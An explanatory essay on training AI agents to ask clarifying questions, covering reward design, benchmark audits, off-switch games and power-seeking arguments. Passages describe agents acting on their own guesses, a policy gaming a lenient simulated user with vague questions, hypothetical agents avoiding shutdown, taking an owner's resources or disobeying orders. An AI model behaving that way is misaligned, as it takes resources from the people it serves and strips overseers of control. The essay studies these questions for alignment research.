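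An ambiguous instruction makes hedging worthwhile again whenever the possible tasks call for different actions and a mistake would do enough harm. Whether a model then hedges depends on the model and on what the instruction leaves out. When the DevOps instructions no longer identified their target, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted about 40% less often, while DeepSeek-v4 acted almost as often as before and usually chose for itself what to change.

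## Can training teach a policy to hedge only when it is in doubt?

If training taught language-model agents to guess, different training might teach them to ask. But an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance too, so the aim is a policy that asks when it is in doubt and otherwise continues with the task. Whether training produces such a policy depends largely on how it rewards asking questions.

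### What does a question earn?

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study this with a game set in a shop. A customer says something like "What size is that jacket?", and the policy has to work out which item they mean. It can name an item, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or ask about something like the item's brand or position. Each question reduces the reward by 0.1, and a scripted customer always answers truthfully. In the gain formula from the corridor, L is 1 and c is 0.1, so asking adds 2p(1−q) − 0.1 to the expected reward.

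Suppose two-thirds of the requests are clear, about the same share as in their training data, and each of the others fits two jackets equally well. The table shows the average reward of three policies under three training conditions. Asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1, even if nobody replies.

| Policy | Nobody replies | Questions are free and always answered | Questions cost 0.1 and are always answered |
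|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always asks once | 0.57 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Asks only when in doubt | 0.63 | 1 | 0.97 |

If nobody answers questions, p is zero and asking never helps. The best policy then guesses the most likely item, even when two are equally likely, and training reinforces the guess. Training that scores one model reply at a time has much the same effect. Khebour and Krishnaswamy suggest that language models may ask so few questions because labels on single replies don't reflect what the answer to a question makes possible.

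When questions carry no penalty and are always answered, a policy that always asks gets as much reward as one that asks only when in doubt, so training doesn't discourage unnecessary questions. Even slight doubt then justifies asking. At q = 0.99, asking gains 0.02 on average. If each question later reduces the benefit to a real user by 0.1, asking at the same q loses 0.08 on average.

Selective asking earns the most only when questions get answers and carry a penalty. Even then, it earns just 0.07 more than always asking, which earns 0.23 more than never asking. A network can therefore gain much more from learning to ask than from learning when not to.

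A policy can learn to ask questions by imitating good examples, but it doesn't learn how much a question is worth. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a policy to imitate an oracle, a program that knows the right item but keeps asking until the replies have ruled out all the others. Imitation treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equal mistakes, although in the game the question loses 0.1 and the wrong answer loses 2. The policy's choices would therefore stay the same if the penalty for questions increased. They then kept this policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a small component that chooses between its questions and its answers. They report that this version chose the best number of questions more consistently than two other reinforcement-learning methods.

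*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a model that soon learned to repeat vague questions when there was no penalty for asking. The researchers rewarded the model for questions that revealed more of the user's goal, and the simulated user was so cooperative that it answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the goal. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user that replied "No, that's all" to such questions, so that only specific ones earned a reward.

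### How CIGAsk rewards questions

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) try to teach a policy when to ask for clarification and what to ask. They tested their method, CIGAsk, mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Of these questions, 16% are ambiguous. One of these asks for the operating loss carryforward when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019.

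The policy first learns from about 1,300 example conversations. It then attempts each training query five times, and in each attempt it can ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user really meant. The training algorithm compares the five attempts and makes the better ones more likely. An attempt can earn three kinds of reward:

- The final answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct one.
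- Each question earns a reward if the user's reply makes the correct answer likelier.
- A bonus of 0.3 goes to attempts that ask about an ambiguous query. Attempts that answer an ambiguous query without asking lose 0.3, as do attempts that ask about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.

To score a question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer y* with and without the user's reply. The information gain is

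$$\mathrm{IG}=\log P(y^*\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without it}).$$

Li and colleagues limit this figure to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3. If "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is 1.10 and the question earns 0.33. A correct answer then brings the total to 1.63. A policy that guesses between the two years, and scores nothing when wrong, earns 0.2 on average after the penalty. On a clear query, a correct answer earns 1 if given directly and 0.7 if it follows a question that changes nothing.

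On the bonus alone, a policy should ask if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the query is ambiguous. (The algorithm rescales the rewards before using them, so these sums show the direction of the incentives but not their exact strength.)

The table compares versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 PACIFIC queries.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
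|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded for answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answers and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answers and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

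When prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, the model asked about clear queries more often than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk did much better, beating that prompt by 0.314, but the version rewarded only for answers got nearly two-thirds of that gain while hardly asking anything. Li and colleagues also ran each version with only one random seed.

Rewarding good answers barely taught the policy to ask, even though asking can improve its answers. After the example conversations, it never asked in the test, so its attempts in training probably contained few questions to learn from. The delivery robot had the same problem when it stopped waiting before it had learned to follow messages. The bonus avoids this problem by directly rewarding the decision to ask.

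The full version still asks for clarification on about a quarter of the clear queries. Because clear queries are much more common in PACIFIC, they would make up about 61% of the queries it asks about. When the same method was applied to another model, Gemma-2-9B, that model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the method doesn't always lead to this much over-asking.

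Li and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with weaker simulated users. In eight hand-checked ambiguous cases, a 7-billion-parameter model answered in line with the user's real intent every time, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so once. CIGAsk asked about 46% of ambiguous queries with the unreliable user, compared with 86% for the reliable one. The gain formula predicts a drop like this when p falls, although the bonus for asking stayed the same here.

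However, the bonus depends on whether someone labelled the query ambiguous, not on how much harm a mistake would do. Training with it therefore doesn't particularly encourage a policy to ask more readily before deleting a workspace than before looking up a number.

### Training a separate model to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* leaves the acting agent unchanged and trains a small second model, the clarifier. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier decides whether to ask the user a question. If it asks, its reward is the change in the average log-probability of the words in the user's true goal. If it stays silent, its reward is zero. In one shoe exchange, asking how the user wanted to pay scored 0.65, while asking them to confirm the order scored −0.05 because the reply added nothing new.

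This reward measures how much the clarifier learns about the goal, even if the information wouldn't change what the agent does. The weak hint in the corridor could still earn a reward, even though it never changed the robot's choice of office.

The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 customer-service conversations from a simulated shop, then tested it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger, untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered average success to 23.0%.

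These gains are small partly because the agents often fail for other reasons. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 17.8% with one. When the user gave every detail at the start, it succeeded on only 18%, so better questions could hardly have raised its success rate further.

The clarifier can also ask too late. In one airline task, the user wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, but the limit could have applied to the price of the upgrade or to the total cost. The clarifier asked which one the user meant only after the agent had bought the upgrade. Training had taught the clarifier to ask, but it had not taught the agent to wait for the answer before committing.

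The clarifier also scores its questions with the same model that is learning to ask them. Li and colleagues found this harmful in CIGAsk, where using the model in training instead of a frozen copy reduced the share of ambiguous queries that CIGAsk asked about from 87.3% to 23.3%. The clarifier's average reward still rose steadily during training. The two methods differ in their data, rewards and division of labour, so it isn't clear why only CIGAsk needed the frozen copy.

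### Estimating doubt without training

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) changes only the prompt. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request is. If the second rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. A single confidence score could not show whether the task was difficult or the request unclear. The rule also links noticing a gap to acting on it, a link that seemed to be missing in the models Su and Cardie tested.

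Matsnev tested five models on household tasks and online shopping, after removing details from half of the requests. He scored them by F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it caught. Compared with asking for a single confidence score, the method raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping.

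If half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67, so the method barely beats constant asking on the household tasks and does worse on shopping. The share of tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask is more informative. It averaged 68% on the household tasks and 49% on shopping, where random guessing would get about 50%. GLM-4.7 chose correctly on 72% of shopping tasks, but when GPT-5.1 asked on a shopping task, the request was complete 73% of the time.

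The extra instructions may also interfere with the task. Across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, average success was 28.6% with the single confidence score and 27.0% with the new method. He found that in runs where only the new method failed, the agent often devoted much of its reasoning to whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action.

One advantage of a prompt over training is that designers can change the threshold for asking without retraining the model. They could lower it before a dangerous action, for example. But the same change can have opposite effects on different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 93% to 98%.

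Training can also be combined with estimates of doubt. *CLAIM* (2026) uses estimates of uncertainty to decide when to ask a question, and reports that on several measures its untrained version was competitive with models trained on examples. Adding reinforcement learning to the trained version made its decisions more stable and its questions better on several benchmarks.

### When a clear instruction doesn't settle the score

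A policy can be uncertain about its task even when the instruction seems clear to a reader. Coding benchmarks often score a policy with automated tests it can't see. If the tests require something the instruction doesn't mention, several reward functions fit the same instruction.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software problems. OpenAI selected problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

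For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gave that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another problem, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some of these have a different problem, such as tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

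The review distinguished between ambiguity that a model can often resolve by reading nearby code and requirements it couldn't reasonably infer. Searching the code is a useful way to hedge when the answer is there, but p is zero when nothing reveals the requirement and nobody answers questions.

Training on tasks with hidden requirements could teach a policy to do more than the user asked. Suppose the tests check only the described fault in 70% of tasks, and also check two related faults in the other 30%. A policy that fixes only the described fault earns 0.7 on average, while one that fixes all three earns 1, provided the tests don't penalise the extra changes. A policy that can't tell which tests it faces therefore does best by always fixing all three, and a user who wanted one small fix would get a larger change. Tests that require an unpredictable function name mostly add noise to the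 reward instead, because the policy can seldom guess the name.

A model may also have memorized the hidden requirement. One problem needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in about that version of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Such memories give the model task cues that the user didn't provide, so a high score doesn't show that it can handle missing information.

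Both audits concern benchmarks, and their reviewers concentrated on tasks that looked suspicious or that models often failed. The audits show that hidden requirements occur in tasks taken from real software projects, but not how common such requirements are in training data.

### Does selective asking carry over to new kinds of ambiguity?

A policy could learn to notice a missing year in a question about a table and still overlook a missing detail in a coding task. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models without special training handled some types of missing information much better than others. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o asked the right question about every gap in numerical precision and about two-thirds of the gaps in units. Models did much worse when the missing information was hidden logic or the order of steps.

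Li and colleagues report that CIGAsk transfers to two other datasets, but they retrained it on each one. They also tested the version trained on PACIFIC on general-knowledge questions, without retraining it. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% of those in NQ Open, which they take as a sign that it remained selective.

Low rates show that the policy didn't start asking about everything, but not that it asked about the right questions. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk partly on AmbigNQ, which comes from the same source as NQ Open and in which 79% of the questions are ambiguous. If even half the questions in NQ Open are ambiguous, the policy asked about fewer than one in five of the ambiguous ones.

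The airline tasks are a better test of transfer, because the clarifier had trained only on shop conversations and the airline tasks used different tools. Average success on them rose by 5.4 percentage points across the five agents. When a language model's rating of the questions replaced information gain as the training reward, the clarifier did as well as the information-gain version on shop tasks with one of the agents, but success on airline tasks was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain version and 14.3% with no clarifier.

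There were only 50 airline tasks, so a difference of three points is one or two tasks per run. The test also scores only whether the agent succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the clarifier asked only when the request was unclear. Although the setting was new, the user was still a customer with details left to reveal, so the kind of ambiguity was much the same.

To test transfer more directly, researchers could leave one kind of ambiguity, such as conflicting instructions, out of training and then run the policy on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether that ambiguity is present. They could also change the penalty for asking a question and the damage from a mistake, without retraining the policy, to see whether its hedging depends on its uncertainty and the stakes or only on ambiguous wording.

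## Does hedging make a policy cautious or power-seeking?

Suppose a gardening robot has the morning free. At noon its owner will ask it to trim the hedge or mow the lawn, with equal probability. Doing the requested job is worth 1. Trimming takes one battery, which the robot has, and mowing takes two. The robot could polish the patio this morning, which is worth 0.1 but drains its battery for the rest of the day. It could instead save the battery, or save it and also take the one from its owner's electric bicycle.

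| Morning plan | If the owner wants the hedge trimmed | If the owner wants the lawn mowed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the patio | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Save the battery | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Save it and take the bicycle's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same calculation supports saving the robot's battery, which looks cautious, and taking the bicycle's, which looks like a grab for resources. Each action raises the average, across the two jobs, of the best the robot could do at noon. The calculation also supports staying on until then, since the robot can't do either job if someone has switched it off.

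Which behaviour earns more reward depends partly on how the robot learns its task. If the owner has to cycle into the village that morning to find out which job is needed, and the robot takes the battery, the request never comes. The robot then has to guess and earns 0.5, so the second battery gains it nothing. If the owner already knows the job and will phone at noon, the robot loses nothing by leaving them without a bicycle.

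The answer also depends on whose options count. Suppose every reward function the robot considers possible gives the owner's bicycle ride a value of b. The robot then takes the battery only if b is less than 0.5. If the reward functions all leave out the ride instead, the robot takes the battery however much the ride matters to the owner.

### Starting work before the task is known

A robot that is unsure of its task can still act. In an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah gives an example from his paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot should make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants and then add it.

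Shah contrasts what he calls reward learning with assistance games. In reward learning, one module infers what people want and another acts on its conclusions, so the robot can't plan around something it will learn later. In an assistance game, such as the delayed specification game, the robot and the person share a goal that only the person knows, and a single module both learns and acts. The robot asks Alice about the filling because her answer will help it make the right pie.

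Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, apply similar reasoning to AUP and other penalties on side effects. These methods leave out the possibility that the agent will learn more about its reward, and they penalise a whole plan if any step in it would have a large impact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the agent started the plan, paused when its next action would destroy option value, and then got more information. They measure the impact of an action as the average loss it causes compared with doing nothing:

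$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_k\left[\max\left(Q_k(s,\varnothing)-Q_k(s,a),\,0\right)\right].$$

The agent then picks the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) − λ·Impact(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the action's expected reward without the penalty.

Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1 and waiting doesn't reduce the reward. Adding apple is right a third of the time and rules out the other two pies, so its impact is 2/3. If λ is 1 and the penalty is part of the reward, the plan to bake an apple pie is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the robot has no reason to start. If the penalty instead applies only when the robot chooses its next action, making the crust carries no penalty, so the robot makes it and stops before adding a filling. Once Alice asks for cherry, adding cherry has no impact, because the other pies no longer matter.

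This penalty counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. If the gardening robot polishes the patio, it can no longer trim the hedge, an average change of 0.5 across the two jobs, and both methods penalise that. If it takes the bicycle's battery, it gains the ability to mow, also an average change of 0.5, but only AUP penalises that. So a penalty on losses discourages the robot from losing options but not from gaining them at the owner's expense.

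### Keeping people's options open

An assistant can protect the person's options instead of its own. *AvE* (2020) proposes adding the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to influence what happens, to the assistant's ordinary reward. A coefficient sets how much empowerment counts relative to other goals, such as avoiding collisions.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the idea for larger environments. It compares a good assistant to a parent who helps a child to make choices that matter instead of picking the best outcome for the child. The assistant's reward is the mutual information

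$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s),$$

added up over time with discounting. Here a^H is the person's action in state s, and s⁺ is a state they may be in later. The quantity is high if different actions by the person lead to different futures, and zero if their choice makes no difference.

Suppose the gardening robot's owner is equally likely to set off for the village or stay at home. With a working bicycle, that choice determines where they end up, so it has 1 bit of influence. Without the battery, they end up at home either way, so the choice has 0 bits of influence. An assistant with this reward has a reason to leave the bicycle alone, even if nobody told it that the ride matters.

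The paper proves that maximising this influence puts a lower limit on the average reward the person achieves if the person is approximately rational, their possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, every state is reachable, and the horizon is sufficiently long. In experiments, the method did better than earlier ones in a grid where the assistant helps a person get past obstacles, and it worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

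People's goals aren't spread evenly over all possible outcomes, so an assistant could protect many choices a person hardly cares about and sacrifice one they care about a great deal. The method reduces this problem by measuring influence under the person's actual behaviour, so options they never use don't count. But this also means the assistant gets no credit for keeping a fire exit clear if the person has never used it.

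People also often want help that narrows their options. Alice's pie uses up flour she could have used for bread. An assistant that only maximised her influence might leave the flour in the cupboard, so a helpful assistant still needs a way to learn what she wants done.

### When is it worth accepting the off-switch?

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own POWER may prevent correction, even though the agent in their delayed game benefits from the human's message. In the game, the agent learns from the message what its reward has been all along. In practice, a correction may replace an objective that the agent is already pursuing.

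Suppose the gardening robot has a fixed goal of trimming the hedge, and there is a 50% chance that the owner will switch it to mowing. By that goal, the robot scores 1 if it avoids the owner and an average of 0.5 if it accepts any change. A robot whose goal is to do whichever job the owner wants gains from talking to the owner, because it learns which job to do. Whether option value makes a robot welcome correction therefore depends on whether it treats the correction as evidence about its goal.

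The off-switch game is a simple model of this difference. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes the game, which he devised with three colleagues. A robot has an action in mind. It can carry it out, switch itself off, or propose it to a person, who then either allows it or switches the robot off. If u is the value of the action to the person, switching off is worth 0 and the person always decides correctly, proposing is worth

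$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(u,0)\right].$$

If a robot decides alone whether to take an action with utility u, its expected utility is max(E[u], 0). This is never higher than E[max(u, 0)], the value of deferring to a human who allows the action only when it is good. The two are equal if the robot already knows whether the action is good.

As Hadfield-Menell explains, a robot has a reason to accept oversight if it is uncertain about the value of its action and a person's behaviour provides information about that value. The person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the action would have been worse than doing nothing.

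In the table, a wanted action earns 1 and an unwanted one loses 1. People make mistakes, and an owner who is wrong 5% of the time stops 5% of wanted actions and allows 5% of unwanted ones.

| Chance that the owner wants the action | Act without asking | Propose it, owner never errs | Propose it, owner errs 5% of the time | Propose it, owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
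| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If the chance that the action is wanted is q, at least a half, and the owner's error rate is e, the robot should propose it when e is less than 1 − q. In other words, the owner must be less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If an unwanted action loses L instead of 1, the condition becomes

$$(1-q)(1-e)L>qe.$$

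With L = 9, the robot should defer to the owner who errs 5% of the time even at q = 0.99. So when the possible damage is greater, deferring is worthwhile at higher levels of confidence, as waiting was in the corridor.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger hasn't been paying attention. By the time the passenger has taken in what is happening on the road, their judgement may be worse than the car's best guess.

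### When the robot's list of goals is incomplete

The calculation assumes that the robot knows which features of the world might matter to the person. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli used a repeated version, the obedience game, to study what happens when it doesn't. In each round, the person sees ten actions and tells the robot which to take, but the robot can take any of them. A robot that weighs the order against its own estimates does better than one that always obeys, as long as its model covers everything the person cares about.

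If the robot is missing too many of the relevant features, it can be confidently wrong and may disobey in the first round, because the person's choice can look worse than an alternative on every feature the robot represents. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm, because the robot eventually learns to ignore them.

Suppose an owner tells a gardening robot not to touch a bicycle's battery, but none of the rewards the robot considers possible include the bicycle. As far as the robot can tell, the order makes mowing impossible and helps with nothing, so it may conclude that the owner has made a mistake. More observation doesn't necessarily help, because, according to Hadfield-Menell, a robot can't always tell from behaviour alone whether a person is being irrational or cares about something the robot doesn't represent.

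He concludes that a robot should weigh up orders if its designers have identified the relevant features well. Otherwise it should defer, at least for a long initial period. Giving the robot a wider range of possible goals makes it defer more, but people then have to provide more information before it is useful.

### Does deference end when the robot has finished learning?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also objects that a robot that learns its goal from people's behaviour will eventually learn everything their behaviour can teach it. After that, it learns nothing new when somebody reaches for the off switch, so it has no reason to defer.

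A robot that is certain of its goal has no more reason to defer to people when the goal is wrong than when it is right. Not deferring does no harm if the goal is right, because the robot will do what people want anyway. Filan compares this with earlier work by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell says their agent can't learn more about its goal, and accepts oversight only if its designers make it indifferent between the possible outcomes.

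Earlier in the interview, Hadfield-Menell gives a reason to doubt that a robot would ever finish learning what a person wants. People have to spend time and effort working out their preferences, so the best arrangement between a person and a robot would leave the robot uncertain about some of them. But this is only a partial answer, because the robot has to act on its best guess when a question isn't worth the person's effort. People may also change their minds, which would give the robot more to learn if it allows for that possibility.

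Designers can also stop an agent from becoming certain too soon. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheaper flights. The options cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. A standard way to combine what she says with what she has chosen is to multiply the likelihoods. But when the two sources confidently disagree, at least one must rest on a wrong assumption about Alice, and multiplying can produce meaningless results.

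One suggestion is that the assistant spread its belief over the whole range between the two sources. If Alice values an hour at a dollar, the $2 flight is best, and if she values it at two dollars, the $6 flight is best. Neither source would have picked either flight. The assistant should therefore keep all four flights available and ask Alice before it books.

An agent that is more uncertain also pauses more often, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues want it to treat the matter as largely settled when both sources recommend the same behaviour. They acknowledge that this makes the agent less robust if both sources are wrong.

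So far, assistance games have been more useful for analysing these problems than for building systems. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues) reports that researchers have explored them only in simple settings, because the decision problems are intractable and users are hard to model accurately. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) claims the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. He doubted that the available methods could track uncertainty well enough for systems powerful enough to pose that risk.

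### Would clearer instructions make an agent easier to switch off?

An instruction can describe a task precisely without specifying what the agent should do if someone tries to switch it off. Making the task clearer could make the agent less willing to accept being switched off. Suppose clearer wording raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 that the user wants the agent's next action, and the user errs 5% of the time. By the figures in the off-switch table, the agent should defer to the user before the change and act on its own after it.

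An agent that knows its task no longer has a reason to stay available for other tasks, but it still has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. An instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task is different because it changes what counts as success.

Researchers would have to vary these two kinds of clarity separately to find out why a language-model agent avoids shutdown. The table shows what each of three explanations predicts.

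| Why the agent avoids shutdown | Describe the task more clearly | State that shutdown takes priority |
|---|---|---|
| It is staying available until it learns its task | Accepts shutdown once the known task is done | Accepts shutdown |
| It is unsure whether the user would rather let it finish | Little change, or avoids shutdown more | Accepts shutdown |
| It has a learned goal or habit that favours staying on | Little change | Little change |

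The last column is hard to interpret. An agent that tends to stay on might still obey a forceful instruction, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have asked more questions because its instructions told it not to guess. An agent that keeps going may have failed to use the instruction, like the robots that reached for the wrong object.

A better test might give the agent a fact instead of an order, for example that a colleague will finish the work if it stops. An agent that stays on only to get the task done should then accept shutdown more readily, while one that has staying on as a goal in itself should behave about the same.

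### From a hedge to a lasting drive

The gardening robot has a use for the bicycle's battery only while the owner might still ask it to mow. Once the owner asks it to trim the hedge, it no longer needs the second battery. Hedging would become a lasting drive only if training left the policy with a goal or habit that favours extra options even when its task doesn't need them.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study what could follow if training does instil a goal. They define training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, an agent in the game CoinRun always found the coin at the end of the level, so its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to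 the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. It can't reach any state that it visited in training, so its training behaviour is compatible with any rewards in the states it can reach. The counting argument from Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example applies to the compatible goals. If the agent can keep returning to any of n states, at least n goals favour continuing for each one that favours shutdown. With nine states, at least 90% of these goals favour continuing.

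A state counts towards n only if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than one. A state where the agent can stay permanently must be at most 22 steps away to count at γ = 0.9, but it can be up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99, so agents that discount the future less have more reasons to avoid shutdown.

This argument doesn't involve hedging, because the agent knows the goal it has learned. It also depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list, most importantly that training instils a goal and that this goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones. The random choice makes the result depend on how the model divides up the world, as in Thorstad's Dreamland example. They also assume that no reward is negative. If the agent disliked every state it could reach by continuing, shutdown would be the better choice.

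Training on hidden tasks would affect which goals are compatible with a policy's behaviour, but it wouldn't always favour keeping options open. A delivery robot waits in the corridor as if it likes being there, but when the message comes, it earns its reward by entering an office that locks behind it. A robot that valued open options more than the delivery would have stayed in the corridor, so the robot's behaviour rules out that goal. It doesn't rule out a preference for the corridor too weak to delay the delivery. The training also doesn't determine what the robot would do in places it never visited.

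Even an agent with a lasting goal might not pursue power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

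Thorstad argues that agents won't always pursue something just because it is useful, since they have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the gardening robot leaves the battery alone if its possible rewards give the owner's ride a value of more than 0.5.

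The robot does this only because its rewards include the ride. The obedience game shows how badly an agent can behave when its goals leave out something people care about, so the disagreement is largely about whether training will produce such agents. Thorstad expects that capable language models will usually recognise serious harms. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the harm in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do while working on a task.

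Thorstad also questions the step from avoiding shutdown to taking power. An agent that resists being switched off threatens humanity only if it is already pursuing something dangerous, and resistance to shutdown doesn't show that it is. He cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering people might close some of those options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

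These objections mainly target the strongest of the three claims, and Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish it. An agent could do harm on a much smaller scale without any lasting drive for power. For example, the gardening robot takes its owner's battery because it doesn't yet know which job it must do at noon.
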